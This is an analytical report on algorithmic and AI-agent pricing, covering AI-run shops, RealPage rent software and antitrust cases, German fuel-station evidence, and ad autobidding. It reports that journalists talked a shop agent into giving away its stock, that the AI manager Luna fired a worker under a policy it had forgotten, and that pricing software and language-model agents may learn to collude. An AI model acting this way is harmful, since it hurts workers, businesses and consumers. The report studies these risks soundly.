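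Fetcherr has also announced Virgin Atlantic, WestJet and Azul as customers, but the announcements don't show how many fares its software prices or who approves them. It is also unclear whether a language model sets Delta's fares. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions Delta as a large-scale use of generative AI in pricing, but Fetcherr describes its technology as a "large market model" that learns from market data. Experiments on collusion between language models may therefore not apply to Fetcherr's system.

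### Language model agents that ran real shops

The best-documented case of a language model setting real prices is Project Vend. In spring 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a messaging service. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* adds that it controlled the prices at the automated checkout. People restocked the shelves. Claudius operated at level 4 because it also negotiated discounts.

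The shop lost money, going from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost and offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. It raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It also turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

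For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened shops in New York and London. It also gave Claudius a second AI agent as its "CEO" and better tools, including payment links that let it collect money before ordering a product. The business became profitable, and The Decoder reports that weeks with negative margins largely stopped.

The AI manager probably contributed little to the improvement. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Anthropic found that refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought that a simpler change, making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, had helped more. The models, tools and procedures all changed between the two phases, so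 the results don't show how much each contributed.

Hostile customers remained a problem. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar agent in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A seller that lets an agent bargain with the public needs a price floor that the agent can't change.

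Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where the company gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna. In August Luna fired an employee for lateness. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. This is a worrying sign for any job that involves keeping to a pricing policy. By September the shop was short of customers and losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a local news report. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, suspects that the shop exists mainly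 to promote Andon Labs.

These trials show that a business can let a language model set its prices. They are weak evidence about collusion, because none involved a rival shop with its own agent responding to the same market. Their losses are also a poor guide to what agents can do now, since Project Vend used models from 2025 and much stronger ones are available.

Larger companies are building products that could bring such agents to many more sellers. *Amazon’s Seller AI Graduates From Chatbot to Operating System* (PYMNTS, September 2026) describes an Amazon assistant meant to do more for merchants without waiting for their questions. The product announcement doesn't establish that the assistant changes anyone's prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points to vendors' designs for agents that connect to a shop's pricing system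 and prepare price changes for a person to approve, which is level 1. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that language model pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale.

Language models may not set every price directly because, as Bichler and colleagues note, asking a model for each price is expensive, especially for cheap goods. They tested having the model choose a range of prices and a probability for each, then having ordinary software draw from that range for the next 25 rounds. A seller could similarly let an agent adjust a repricer's minimum price, maximum price and undercutting rule once a day. Outsiders would see only an ordinary level 2 repricer, even though a level 3 agent was choosing its rules.

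## Rental housing and hotels: rivals using the same software

Sellers on Amazon usually run separate repricers, each using only prices that any shopper could look up. But many large American landlords get rent recommendations from the same company, RealPage, and give it data that they would not show a competitor. A lawsuit accuses casino hotels in Atlantic City of doing much the same with room rates. Landlords and hotels, like airlines, call these pricing tools revenue management software. If the software weakens competition, it does so by the hub-and-spoke route.

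### How shared software recommends a rent

RealPage's best-known pricing product is YieldStar. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing and Housing Justice*, it collects data on occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and seasonal trends, along with the rents that other landlords on the platform charge. RealPage doesn't publish its formula, but Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, pieced together the outline from company documents:

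1. The software forecasts the supply of each type of flat in a building and the demand for it.
2. It estimates how strongly demand responds to rent, partly from the pooled, anonymised rents of many landlords.
3. It calculates a rent for each type of flat and length of lease.
4. The property manager sees the recommendation on a screen with two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates".

Managers reportedly accept 80–90% of the recommendations. This is formally level 1, or level 3 with the "auto accept" setting on.

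The main dispute is about the second step. Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, each occupied apartment costs the landlord $1,000 a month, and the software can raise the rent by 2%, to $1,530. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3% of its tenants for each 1% increase in rent if it acts alone, but only about 1.3% if all the large apartment buildings in the area raise rents together, because tenants then have fewer cheaper places to go. Economists call these percentages elasticities.

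| Who raises the rent by 2% | Tenants left in this building | Its monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | $50,000 |
| This building alone | 94 | $49,820 |
| All large buildings | 97.4 | $51,622 |

The software will leave the rent at $1,500 if it uses the elasticity for a single building, but will recommend the increase to every client if it uses the elasticity for the whole group. Each client will then earn more as long as the others also accept the increase. The manager can't tell from the screen which elasticity the software used.

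The software could end up with the wrong elasticity by accident. Rents and demand both rise in a boom, so a crude statistical analysis can make tenants look less sensitive to rent than they are. Someone could have programmed the software to maximise its clients' combined profit, or it could have learned to do so from experience. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code and can't tell which of these happened, if any did.

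Independent pricing agents find it harder to keep prices high, because each has to learn from experience that rivals will retaliate against a price cut. A shared vendor can recommend high rents to all its clients from the first day, and no retaliation is needed if they mostly follow its advice. A shared vendor is also easier to regulate, because changing its software changes the recommendations all its clients receive.

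### How many homes, and where

RealPage disclosed that 6.7% of rental homes in US metropolitan areas used YieldStar or its successor, AI Revenue Management, as of 2023. Another 3.7% used Lease Rent Options (LRO), a former competitor that RealPage bought in December 2017. Together, these products covered about 4.2 million homes. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), from the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, found that the two products covered at least 10% of all US rentals and nearly one in four apartments in larger buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate 21% for buildings with five or more apartments and over 30% for those with 20 or more. These figures are compatible because they cover different sets of homes.

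The national average hides large local differences. The table uses Calder-Wang and Kim's data for 2019, which cover professionally managed buildings at market rents.

| Area | Buildings using pricing software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Irvine, California | 72 of 78 | 92% |
| Raleigh-Durham | 224 of 504 | 44% |
| Seattle | 573 of 1,331 | 43% |
| Columbus | 44 of 565 | 8% |
| Milwaukee | 13 of 400 | 3% |

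Apartment ownership is much less concentrated than software use. Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The US Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Seattle's apartment market scores 61 when Calder-Wang and Kim group buildings by owner, but 2,796 when they treat all buildings with the same software as one firm. A regulator who looked only at ownership would see hundreds of small competitors.

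### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim matched yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for 37,216 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas with a list of which management companies used pricing software. They built the list by hand from conference surveys, press releases and web searches. They knew only who managed each building in 2019, so some buildings were probably counted as using the software before they did, which would tend to make any effect look smaller.

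They first compared users with non-users in the same metropolitan area and rent bracket. In 2009, during the recession, users charged about 4% less. By 2015 they charged almost 3% more, and their occupancy was 0.7 percentage points lower. Software that only coordinated landlords would have kept rents high in 2009, so the recession result is good evidence that the software helps landlords follow demand. The size of the effect is less certain. Landlords may have adopted the software because of local conditions, so the researchers also predicted adoption from each management company's exposure to it in other cities. That method put the 2009 gap at about 16% rather than 4%.

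The higher rents of 2015 could have come from better demand tracking or from coordination. To separate the two, the researchers compared neighbourhoods within the same metropolitan area. Where YieldStar's share of apartments was ten percentage points higher, its users charged about 0.4% more and their occupancy was 0.4 points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. Strong local demand should have raised both rents and occupancy. Higher rents with lower occupancy look more like coordination, although unobserved differences in costs could produce the same pattern.

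Their most direct test uses a model of how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. From the model, they calculated how far above cost each building would set its rent if it maximised its own profit, and how far if all users of the same software maximised their combined profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two rival estimates of the building's costs:

implied cost = actual rent − predicted markup

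Some features of a market, such as how many similar buildings compete there, affect markups but should be unrelated to unexplained changes in costs. The better theory of pricing is therefore the one whose implied unexplained cost changes don't vary with those features. For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured the theory that YieldStar's users set rents to maximise their combined profit, and that LRO's users separately did the same. There was no significant evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other.

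The difference in markup was about $25 a month per home in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent in the sample. Across 4.2 million homes, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives the yearly total as $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. In the model, the difference would have been $53 a month if all of RealPage's customers had coordinated as one group after it bought LRO.

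The study also finds signs of coordination among LRO's users, even though the Justice Department acknowledged in its complaint that LRO relied less on competitors' private data than YieldStar did. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which the harm comes from sharing private data. Software may be able to coordinate landlords without much private data, or the test may be partly detecting something else. If software can coordinate landlords using public data, banning the exchange of private data would not be enough to prevent it.

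The White House economists arrived at a much larger cost, $70 a month in the buildings that use the software. They started from a standard formula for the most profitable rent:

rent = cost ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ elasticity)

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) uses elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, 4.79 for a single building and 1.93 for all buildings together. It assumes that the elasticity falls in a straight line from the first number to the second as the software's market share rises. With costs unchanged, this implies that rents rise by about 2% when a tenth of the market uses the software, 5% at a quarter and 13% at a half. The calculation assumes that users coordinate rather than testing whether they do, so the $25 estimate is better evidence, though it covers only ten cities and ends in 2019.

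### The defence

RealPage has a reasonable case that its software has a legitimate use. According to its documents, a building's own supply and demand matter much more than a competitor's rents, and the lower rents of 2009 support that claim. Landlords can also change or ignore a recommendation, but this is less reassuring, because a landlord who rejects one recommendation in ten still charges the recommended rent for most flats.

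Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling data can also change rents without collusion, because landlords with better information may set different rents even when each pursues only its own profit. Vendors also have a commercial reason to avoid collusive advice. The economist Joseph Harrington argues that recommending rents above the competitive level could deter new customers. But higher rents could help a vendor keep existing customers, especially once many of those customers' competitors use the same software.

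Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in a PYMNTS article that landlords gain less from coordinating when their buildings are full. A rival with almost no empty flats can't take many tenants from a landlord who raises the rent, so it does little to hold rents down even without coordination. This could explain why the $25 estimate is so small. By the same reasoning, coordination would be worth more when many flats are empty, which is when tenants would otherwise expect lower rents.

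### The RealPage settlement and local bans

Tenants began suing RealPage and its clients in 2022, and the Justice Department sued in August 2024. In November 2025 the department and RealPage agreed on a settlement that changes how the software works. RealPage agreed to:

- stop using competitors' non-public data when the software calculates a rent
- train its models only on non-public data that is at least 12 months old
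- stop modelling local effects for any area smaller than a state
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents
- accept a court-appointed monitor

Under the settlement, RealPage paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing. In February 2026, Calder-Wang and Kim wrote that cases brought by state attorneys general, and others against vendors such as Yardi, were still going on.

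The private case against RealPage shows that it can help defendants when landlords delegate only some of their pricing to software. US courts treat a plain price-fixing agreement between competitors as automatically illegal, but they weigh the harms and benefits of most other arrangements. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), the judge chose the second, more lenient approach partly because landlords had joined at different times and had not handed over their pricing completely.

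Some governments have gone beyond antitrust law. The University of Florida's *Data Debate* lists San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence among the cities that have banned rent-pricing algorithms. San Francisco's ban targets software that uses competitors' non-public data, so landlords there can still use software that relies only on their own records and public listings. In October 2025, New York State passed a law against software that collects data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. McQuade (2025) argues that current antitrust law doesn't deal adequately with schemes like RealPage's, and that new laws should target only the software features that make such schemes harmful.

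These rules could reduce the harm without reducing adoption. A landlord whose software stops using competitors' private data still uses pricing software, so a count of users would not show the change.

### Two rulings on hotel software

Two US appeals courts have ruled in cases over hotels' use of room-pricing software from the same vendor, Cendyn, and reached opposite results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The Third Circuit revived a case against casino hotels in Atlantic City in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026).

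| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | The hotels' separate licences with Cendyn together raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another to fix prices through Cendyn |
| Competitors' private data | No claim that the software pooled it | Alleged pooling of current prices and occupancy |
| Freedom to set other prices | The licences did not require hotels to follow the advice | Hotels had the final say, but allegedly faced obstacles to using it |
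| Result | Case dismissed | Case continues |

The Las Vegas guests originally claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision, Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*, the guests dropped this claim on appeal. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to decide only whether the licences themselves restrained competition. It held that they did not, because each hotel could buy the same software as its rivals and still compete with them on price.

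The Atlantic City guests kept their claim of an agreement and supported it with much more detail. They allege that Cendyn's Rainmaker software continuously collected each hotel's private prices and occupancy, combined them with competitors' data, and uploaded new room rates to the hotel's system several times a day. They also allege that staff needed special permission to override a rate, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff overrode rates. The complaint also quotes a former Cendyn executive who urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

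According to the complaint, the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time. The Third Circuit thought this supported the inference of an agreement, and rejected the argument that the hotels' right to override the software disproved one. But acceptance alone is weak evidence, because a hotel may follow good advice for its own reasons. The nine hotels studied by Garcia and colleagues also accepted most of their software's changes. The 90% figure matters more alongside the alleged data pooling, because a hotel that expects its competitors to follow advice based on shared data has less reason to undercut them.

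The court also relied on the economics of casino hotels, which earn more from gambling than from rooms and so have a strong reason to cut room rates when rooms are empty. The complaint alleges that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more. Some of that increase is inflation, since US consumer prices rose by about 14% over those years. The judges nonetheless wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping rates high in these conditions. That goes too far, because the pandemic also changed travel and hotel costs between 2019 and 2022.

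At this stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true, and they made no finding about how the software works. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) notes that sharing a pricing tool is still not automatically illegal. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), sees an emerging consensus that such cases can proceed if plaintiffs allege the vendor pooled competitors' private data, and will fail otherwise.

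Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, say the Third Circuit's Atlantic City ruling may conflict with the Ninth Circuit's Las Vegas ruling, which could lead to Supreme Court review. The conflict is narrower than the results suggest, because the Ninth Circuit never ruled on an alleged agreement between the hotels. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026, three months before the Atlantic City ruling.

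### Adoption through a single vendor

In rental housing, most sellers in a local market can come to rely on pricing software without any of them using an autonomous agent. In 2019, such software covered more than half of the buildings in 29 of the 200 market segments that Calder-Wang and Kim studied, each segment being one rent bracket in one metropolitan area. Nationally, it covered only about a tenth of rentals. Anyone making a forecast about rental housing therefore needs to specify whether the market is a country, a city or a neighbourhood.

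Adoption was also uneven. The share of apartments in the sample that used pricing software rose from 2% in 2006 to 25% in 2011, then took eight more years to reach 34%. The early surge came from a few large management companies, which could each adopt the software for tens of thousands of homes at once. By the end of 2011, 17 of the 20 largest had adopted it. Extending the 2006–2011 trend in a straight line would have given a forecast of more than 60% by 2019.

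Concentration among vendors can rise even faster than adoption. RealPage's share of apartments in the sample went from 17% in 2016 to 31% in 2017, almost entirely because it bought LRO. The two products' databases stayed separate, and the researchers found no significant effect of the purchase on rents in the following year. Forecasters should therefore check whether a merged vendor has actually combined its data and software before treating its customers as one group.

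Landlords also rarely drop their pricing software. RealPage reported that about 96.5% of its customers renewed in 2019. If a vendor with a similar renewal rate replaced its recommendation software with a pricing agent, thousands of buildings could move to level 3 in one update. A survey asking landlords whether they had recently adopted AI pricing might miss the change, because they would not have bought anything new.

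## Fuel stations: the clearest field evidence

Germany publishes the price at every fuel station minute by minute, so researchers can see what happens when businesses adopt pricing software in much more detail than in rental housing, where they work with yearly rents and a hand-compiled list of users. The CMA names only two real-world studies in its list of evidence for concern about algorithmic collusion. One is Musolff's work on Amazon sellers, and the other is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which followed German stations from 2016 to 2018.

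Fuel suits pricing software for several reasons. Petrol is nearly the same product everywhere, so drivers choose largely by price and location. Each station has few close rivals. Harrington (2024) adds that fuel prices can change several times a day, often in cycles of a sharp rise followed by a slow fall, which leaves room for an outside vendor to improve on a station's existing pricing rule.

Public prices help too. Since 2013, German stations have had to report each price change to a government unit, which passes it on to apps and navigation systems. The government wanted to help drivers find cheap fuel and was worried about tacit collusion. But the same data let a station's software detect and punish a rival's price cut almost at once.

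### What the software takes in and returns

Vendors reveal little about their products. The January 2021 working paper, an earlier version of the German study, gives the most detail on software from a2i Systems, a Danish company that sold it to the fuel retailer OK Benzin in 2011. Its design grew out of research on how to get children to move more in playgrounds. The software repeats three steps:

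1. It collects the station's own prices and sales, competitors' prices, and conditions such as traffic.
2. A neural network estimates the result of different prices, probably in sales, revenue or profit.
3. It sets the pump price that best meets the station's goal.

The owner can choose a goal, such as keeping market share, and set limits, such as a minimum price. One vendor said that 80–90% of station owners don't customise or interfere with the default operation. If that figure is right, pricing at most of these stations is level 3 in practice.

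Nobody outside these companies knows whether the software experiments with prices. A program that sometimes tries less profitable prices might learn that high prices are more profitable in the long run, but one that only picks the best immediate response to rivals' past behaviour can't learn to collude. The published description of a2i's software doesn't mention experiments, but it suggests that the software plans ahead, which could also weaken competition when stations react quickly.

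### How the researchers inferred adoption

The researchers looked for sudden changes in each station's pricing, an approach they also set out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022). Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in the version that the journal accepted:

1. For each station, measure four behaviours: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather.
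2. For each behaviour, find the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a sudden change, called a structural break.
3. Count the station as an adopter if its strongest breaks in at least two behaviours fall within four weeks of each other.

About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software appears to have become widely available in Germany, judging by vendors' promotional material. The 2021 version used three behaviours, replacing the oil and weather measures with the size of price changes. In that version, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and stations with a break in response time cut it from 64 minutes to 54.

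Adopters differed from other stations from the start. They were in denser areas and faced more competition, and they may also have had better managers. To account for these differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, a kind of predictor economists call an instrument. A brand's head office can encourage adoption by subsidising equipment and training staff, but it is unlikely to choose software for the whole brand because of conditions at one station. When the brand's share was ten percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to have adopted.

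The result depends heavily on this instrument, because a simpler comparison of the same stations before and after adoption found almost no effect on margins. If a head office changed its pricing strategy in 2017 for reasons unrelated to the software, its stations could show both structural breaks and higher margins, and the estimate would wrongly include that increase in the software's effect. Two checks give some reassurance. An unrelated brand's adoption share had no effect, and predicting adoption from local broadband quality gave similar but somewhat larger effects.

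### What happened to margins

A station's margin here is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price. It averaged about 8.3 cents a litre. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only for stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov put the average increase at about 15%, and at almost 40% in these small markets when every station adopted. A notice for a July 2024 talk by Ershov gives 30% for the small markets, so the size of the increase is less certain than the pattern.

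The 2021 version found a smaller average increase, 9%, and broke the effect down in cents. The ranges in the table follow from its standard errors.

| Stations in the postal code | Who adopted | Change in margin, cents per litre | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That station | +0.3 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| Two or more | The station measured | +0.9 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Two | One of the two | −0.8 | −2.4 to +0.8 |
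| Two | Both | +3.2 | +0.8 to +5.6 |

The contrast between stations with and without competitors is weaker than it first appears, because the two ranges overlap. A station alone in its postal code may also have a rival just over the boundary. About 94% of German stations had another within five kilometres. The conclusions held when the analysis was repeated with markets drawn as circles of one kilometre around each station.

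The comparison within two-station markets is more convincing. A brand-wide change of strategy should have raised margins even where only one station adopted, but margins there didn't rise. However, the range is wide, from 0.8 cents (10% of the usual margin) to 5.6 cents (67%), because both stations adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 such markets.

Drivers would have noticed the change much less than the stations did. Where both stations adopted, the average pump price rose by about 4 cents a litre, or 3%, which adds about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. An economy-wide estimate that assumes collusion raises prices by 10% therefore assumes an effect more than three times as large as this one.

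### Margins took about a year to rise

In the 2021 version, margins in markets where both stations had adopted were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the increase after a year was statistically significant at the 95% level, so the researchers describe a delay of about a year. A gradual rise fits the estimates just as well, and few markets had data from long after both stations adopted.

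The stations also became 18 percentage points more likely to follow each other's price cuts within five minutes. Their responses to price increases showed no similar change. The station that usually charged more had previously undercut its rival on about 10% of days, but it practically stopped doing so. A cut that a rival matches within minutes wins few customers, so stations have little reason to make one. Fast matching also happens in fierce price competition, but then margins should fall.

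The researchers see the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. The comparison is loose because a station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, while the simulated algorithms typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Commercial software could learn faster, since it starts with historical data and may recalculate a price far more often than it changes it. But a slow rise doesn't show that software was responsible, because human cartels can be slow too. The working paper cites vitamin makers whose cartels took several years to raise their prices.

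### What else could explain the rise

Margins rose only when both stations adopted the software, which better forecasts of demand or wholesale costs don't easily explain. Such forecasts could raise margins without weakening competition, but they should help a station whether or not its neighbour has the same software. Software that had failed to learn to compete would probably have produced margins that started high and then fell. Brown and MacKay's theory, in which a fast seller softens competition with a slow one, predicts higher prices when just one station adopts, but the German data show no such increase.

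A shared vendor is harder to rule out. *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review from 2021, notes that it is unclear whether the stations used the same algorithm. If neighbours had the same supplier, it could have coordinated their prices (hub-and-spoke collusion), rather than separate systems learning to keep prices high. The delay is slight evidence against this, since a vendor could have coordinated its clients from the first day. Clark and Ershov call for competition authorities to take a census of fuel pricing software, which would help settle the question.

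The vendors' identities are also uncertain. Harrington writes that stations in Germany widely adopted a2i's software, and a German trade magazine reported in 2017 that it was available there. But a2i told the researchers that it was never active in the German market.

The method can also misclassify stations. It misses any that adopted before 2016, and any whose software didn't noticeably change their pricing pattern. It could also count a station as an adopter when it was only reacting to a neighbour's new software, but this doesn't always happen, because in about 390 two-station markets only one station showed the breaks. Random errors would tend to make the measured effect too small. A local change that altered both stations' pricing at once would be a more serious problem, but leaving out the 30 or so markets where both appeared to adopt in the same month barely changed the results.

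The study is good evidence that neighbouring stations competed less after both changed how they priced, but weaker evidence that AI systems learned to collude without human help. Friberg's Swedish records identify which stations adopted AI, so researchers don't have to guess, but too few stations there used it to show what happens when all local rivals do.

### Germany's noon rule

Since 1 April 2026, after an energy crisis triggered by the Iran war, Germany has allowed stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), an early evaluation from the research institute ZEW, estimates that the rule raised petrol margins by 5–6 cents a litre, with no significant effect on diesel. The petrol increase is larger than the one in the 2021 study where both stations adopted pricing software. But the estimate comes from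 an unusually turbulent period, and a rule that weakened competition would probably affect diesel too.

The rule could plausibly raise margins. A station can immediately cut a noon price that is too high but has to wait a day to raise one that is too low, so it is safer to start high. The rule also gives all stations the same moment to raise prices. And it doesn't slow retaliation, because a station can still match a rival's cut within minutes. To make collusion by software harder, a regulator would need to slow those responses as well.

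The government's first evaluation found steadier prices, with only six or seven changes a day, but probably no savings for drivers, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. In a survey by the independent stations' association, just over two-thirds wanted to abolish the rule (Express, *Wirkt preistreibend*). The motoring club ADAC also wants to end it (Hesse, 2026, *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen*). Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel* describes many deviations from the rule in the federal cartel office's data, which state authorities are examining. By late September 2026, the rule's possible abolition was before the Bundesrat, which represents the German states (ntv, 2026, *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?*).

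The rule changed almost every station's pricing pattern in April 2026, so forecasters who look for sudden changes could mistake its effect for a wave of software adoption.

### Using the German evidence in a forecast

The study provides a rare adoption curve for software that probably works at level 3. In the 2021 version, more than half of the adoption dates fell in the spring and summer of 2017. Adoption then grew unevenly, and by the end of 2018 each of the five largest brands still had the software at fewer than 40% of its stations. The working paper compares this with electronic payment at Canadian fuel stations, where fewer than half of the leading brands' stations had adopted the technology after ten years. A fast first year is therefore weak evidence that adoption will soon be nearly complete. The method behind the German curve also gives each station at most one adoption date, so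 it can't detect a station that later drops the software.

The national adoption rate was also a poor guide to where prices rose. About a fifth of German stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but in two-station markets, margins increased only where both stations had adopted, which was about 8% of those markets. Forecasters therefore need to know which stations compete with one another and how many of each station's rivals have adopted.

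Forecasters should not apply the year-long delay directly to language model agents, which reached supracompetitive prices within 300 rounds in experiments by Fish and colleagues. If each price change counts as a round, a station that changes its prices nine times a day would complete 300 rounds in about five weeks. Real markets are noisier than those experiments, so five weeks is closer to a lower limit than a prediction.

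Evidence takes much longer to appear than the price increase. The software spread in 2017 and margins had risen by the end of 2018. The first version of the study dates from 2020 and the journal published it in 2024, even though every station's prices were public. Forecasts should therefore date the start of collusion much earlier than the point when researchers will have shown it.

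## Advertising auctions: a market already run by bidding software

Software handles more of the pricing in online advertising than in any of the markets above. In autobidding, software bids in auctions to meet an advertiser's goal and budget. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) describes this as the prevalent way to manage campaigns. An autobidder works for the buyer, an advertiser buying space from a website, app or search engine, while repricers and fuel stations' pricing software work for the seller.

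### How an ad auction works

When someone searches for hiking boots or opens a news page, an auction for the ad space takes place in a fraction of a second:

1. The site or app offers the chance to show one ad to this viewer, called an impression.
2. Each advertiser's software predicts what the impression is worth, for example from the chance that the viewer will buy something.
3. The software submits a bid, and the highest bidder usually wins.
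4. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction, or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

If the two highest bids are 50 cents and 30 cents, the winner pays 50 cents in a first-price auction and 30 cents in a second-price auction. In a second-price auction, advertisers can safely bid what the impression is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. In a first-price auction, they would rather bid just above their strongest rival's bid. Google switched its ad exchange from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019.

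### Turning a goal into bids

An advertiser typically gives the software a daily budget and a target, such as at least $4 of sales for every $1 spent on ads. The software then chooses every bid, which makes autobidding level 3. The Google researchers Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, give the standard form of the problem:

maximise Σ xⱼvⱼ

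subject to Σ pⱼ ≤ B and Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ × Σ pⱼ

For each auction j, x is 1 if the advertiser wins and 0 if it loses, v is the predicted value of the impression, and p is the payment. B is the budget and τ is the required return. In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid the same multiple of every impression's value:

bid = multiplier × predicted value

The advertiser then wins every impression that costs less than this multiple of the impression's value, so it buys the impressions that offer the most value for their price. The best bid in a first-price auction can be more complicated.

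The right multiplier depends on rivals' bids, which the software can't know in advance. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) gives a simple rule for finding it, in which the software raises the multiplier while the return is above the target and cuts it when the return falls below.

Suppose a boot shop has an ad budget of $600 a day and requires a return of $4 in sales per dollar spent. Every day it can bid in second-price auctions for 1,000 impressions on each of three sites. An impression is worth $1.00 in expected sales on a hiking site, $0.80 on a weather site and $0.50 on a news site. The highest rival bids are $0.15, $0.22 and $0.22, respectively.

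| Day | Multiplier | Sites won | Sales | Cost | Return | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Hiking | $1,000 | $150 | 6.7 | Raise |
| 2 | 0.35 | Hiking, weather | $1,800 | $370 | 4.9 | Raise |
| 3 | 0.45 | All three | $2,300 | $590 | 3.9 | Cut |

On day 4 the software goes back to 0.35. If the budget had been only $300, it would have run out on day 2, and the software would have cut the multiplier even though the return was well above the target. Real systems can adjust after every auction, but according to *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), they may not have data on what an impression was worth until some time after paying for it.

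### How much ad spending is automated

The big platforms mostly publish figures for their branded campaign products, not for automated bidding itself. The most useful figures are for Meta's Advantage+ products, which automate the choice of audience, ad placement and budget. According to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026), these products were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's total ad revenue for that quarter was $59.4 billion. Advantage+ therefore accounted for about 32% of Meta's annualized ad revenue. The share that involves bidding software is probably much higher, because campaigns outside Advantage+ can also use automated bidding.

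The annual rate was $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*. Some of the growth reflects a change in default settings. PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* reports that Meta made automated campaigns the default for sales, leads and app promotion during 2025, though advertisers can still choose manual controls.

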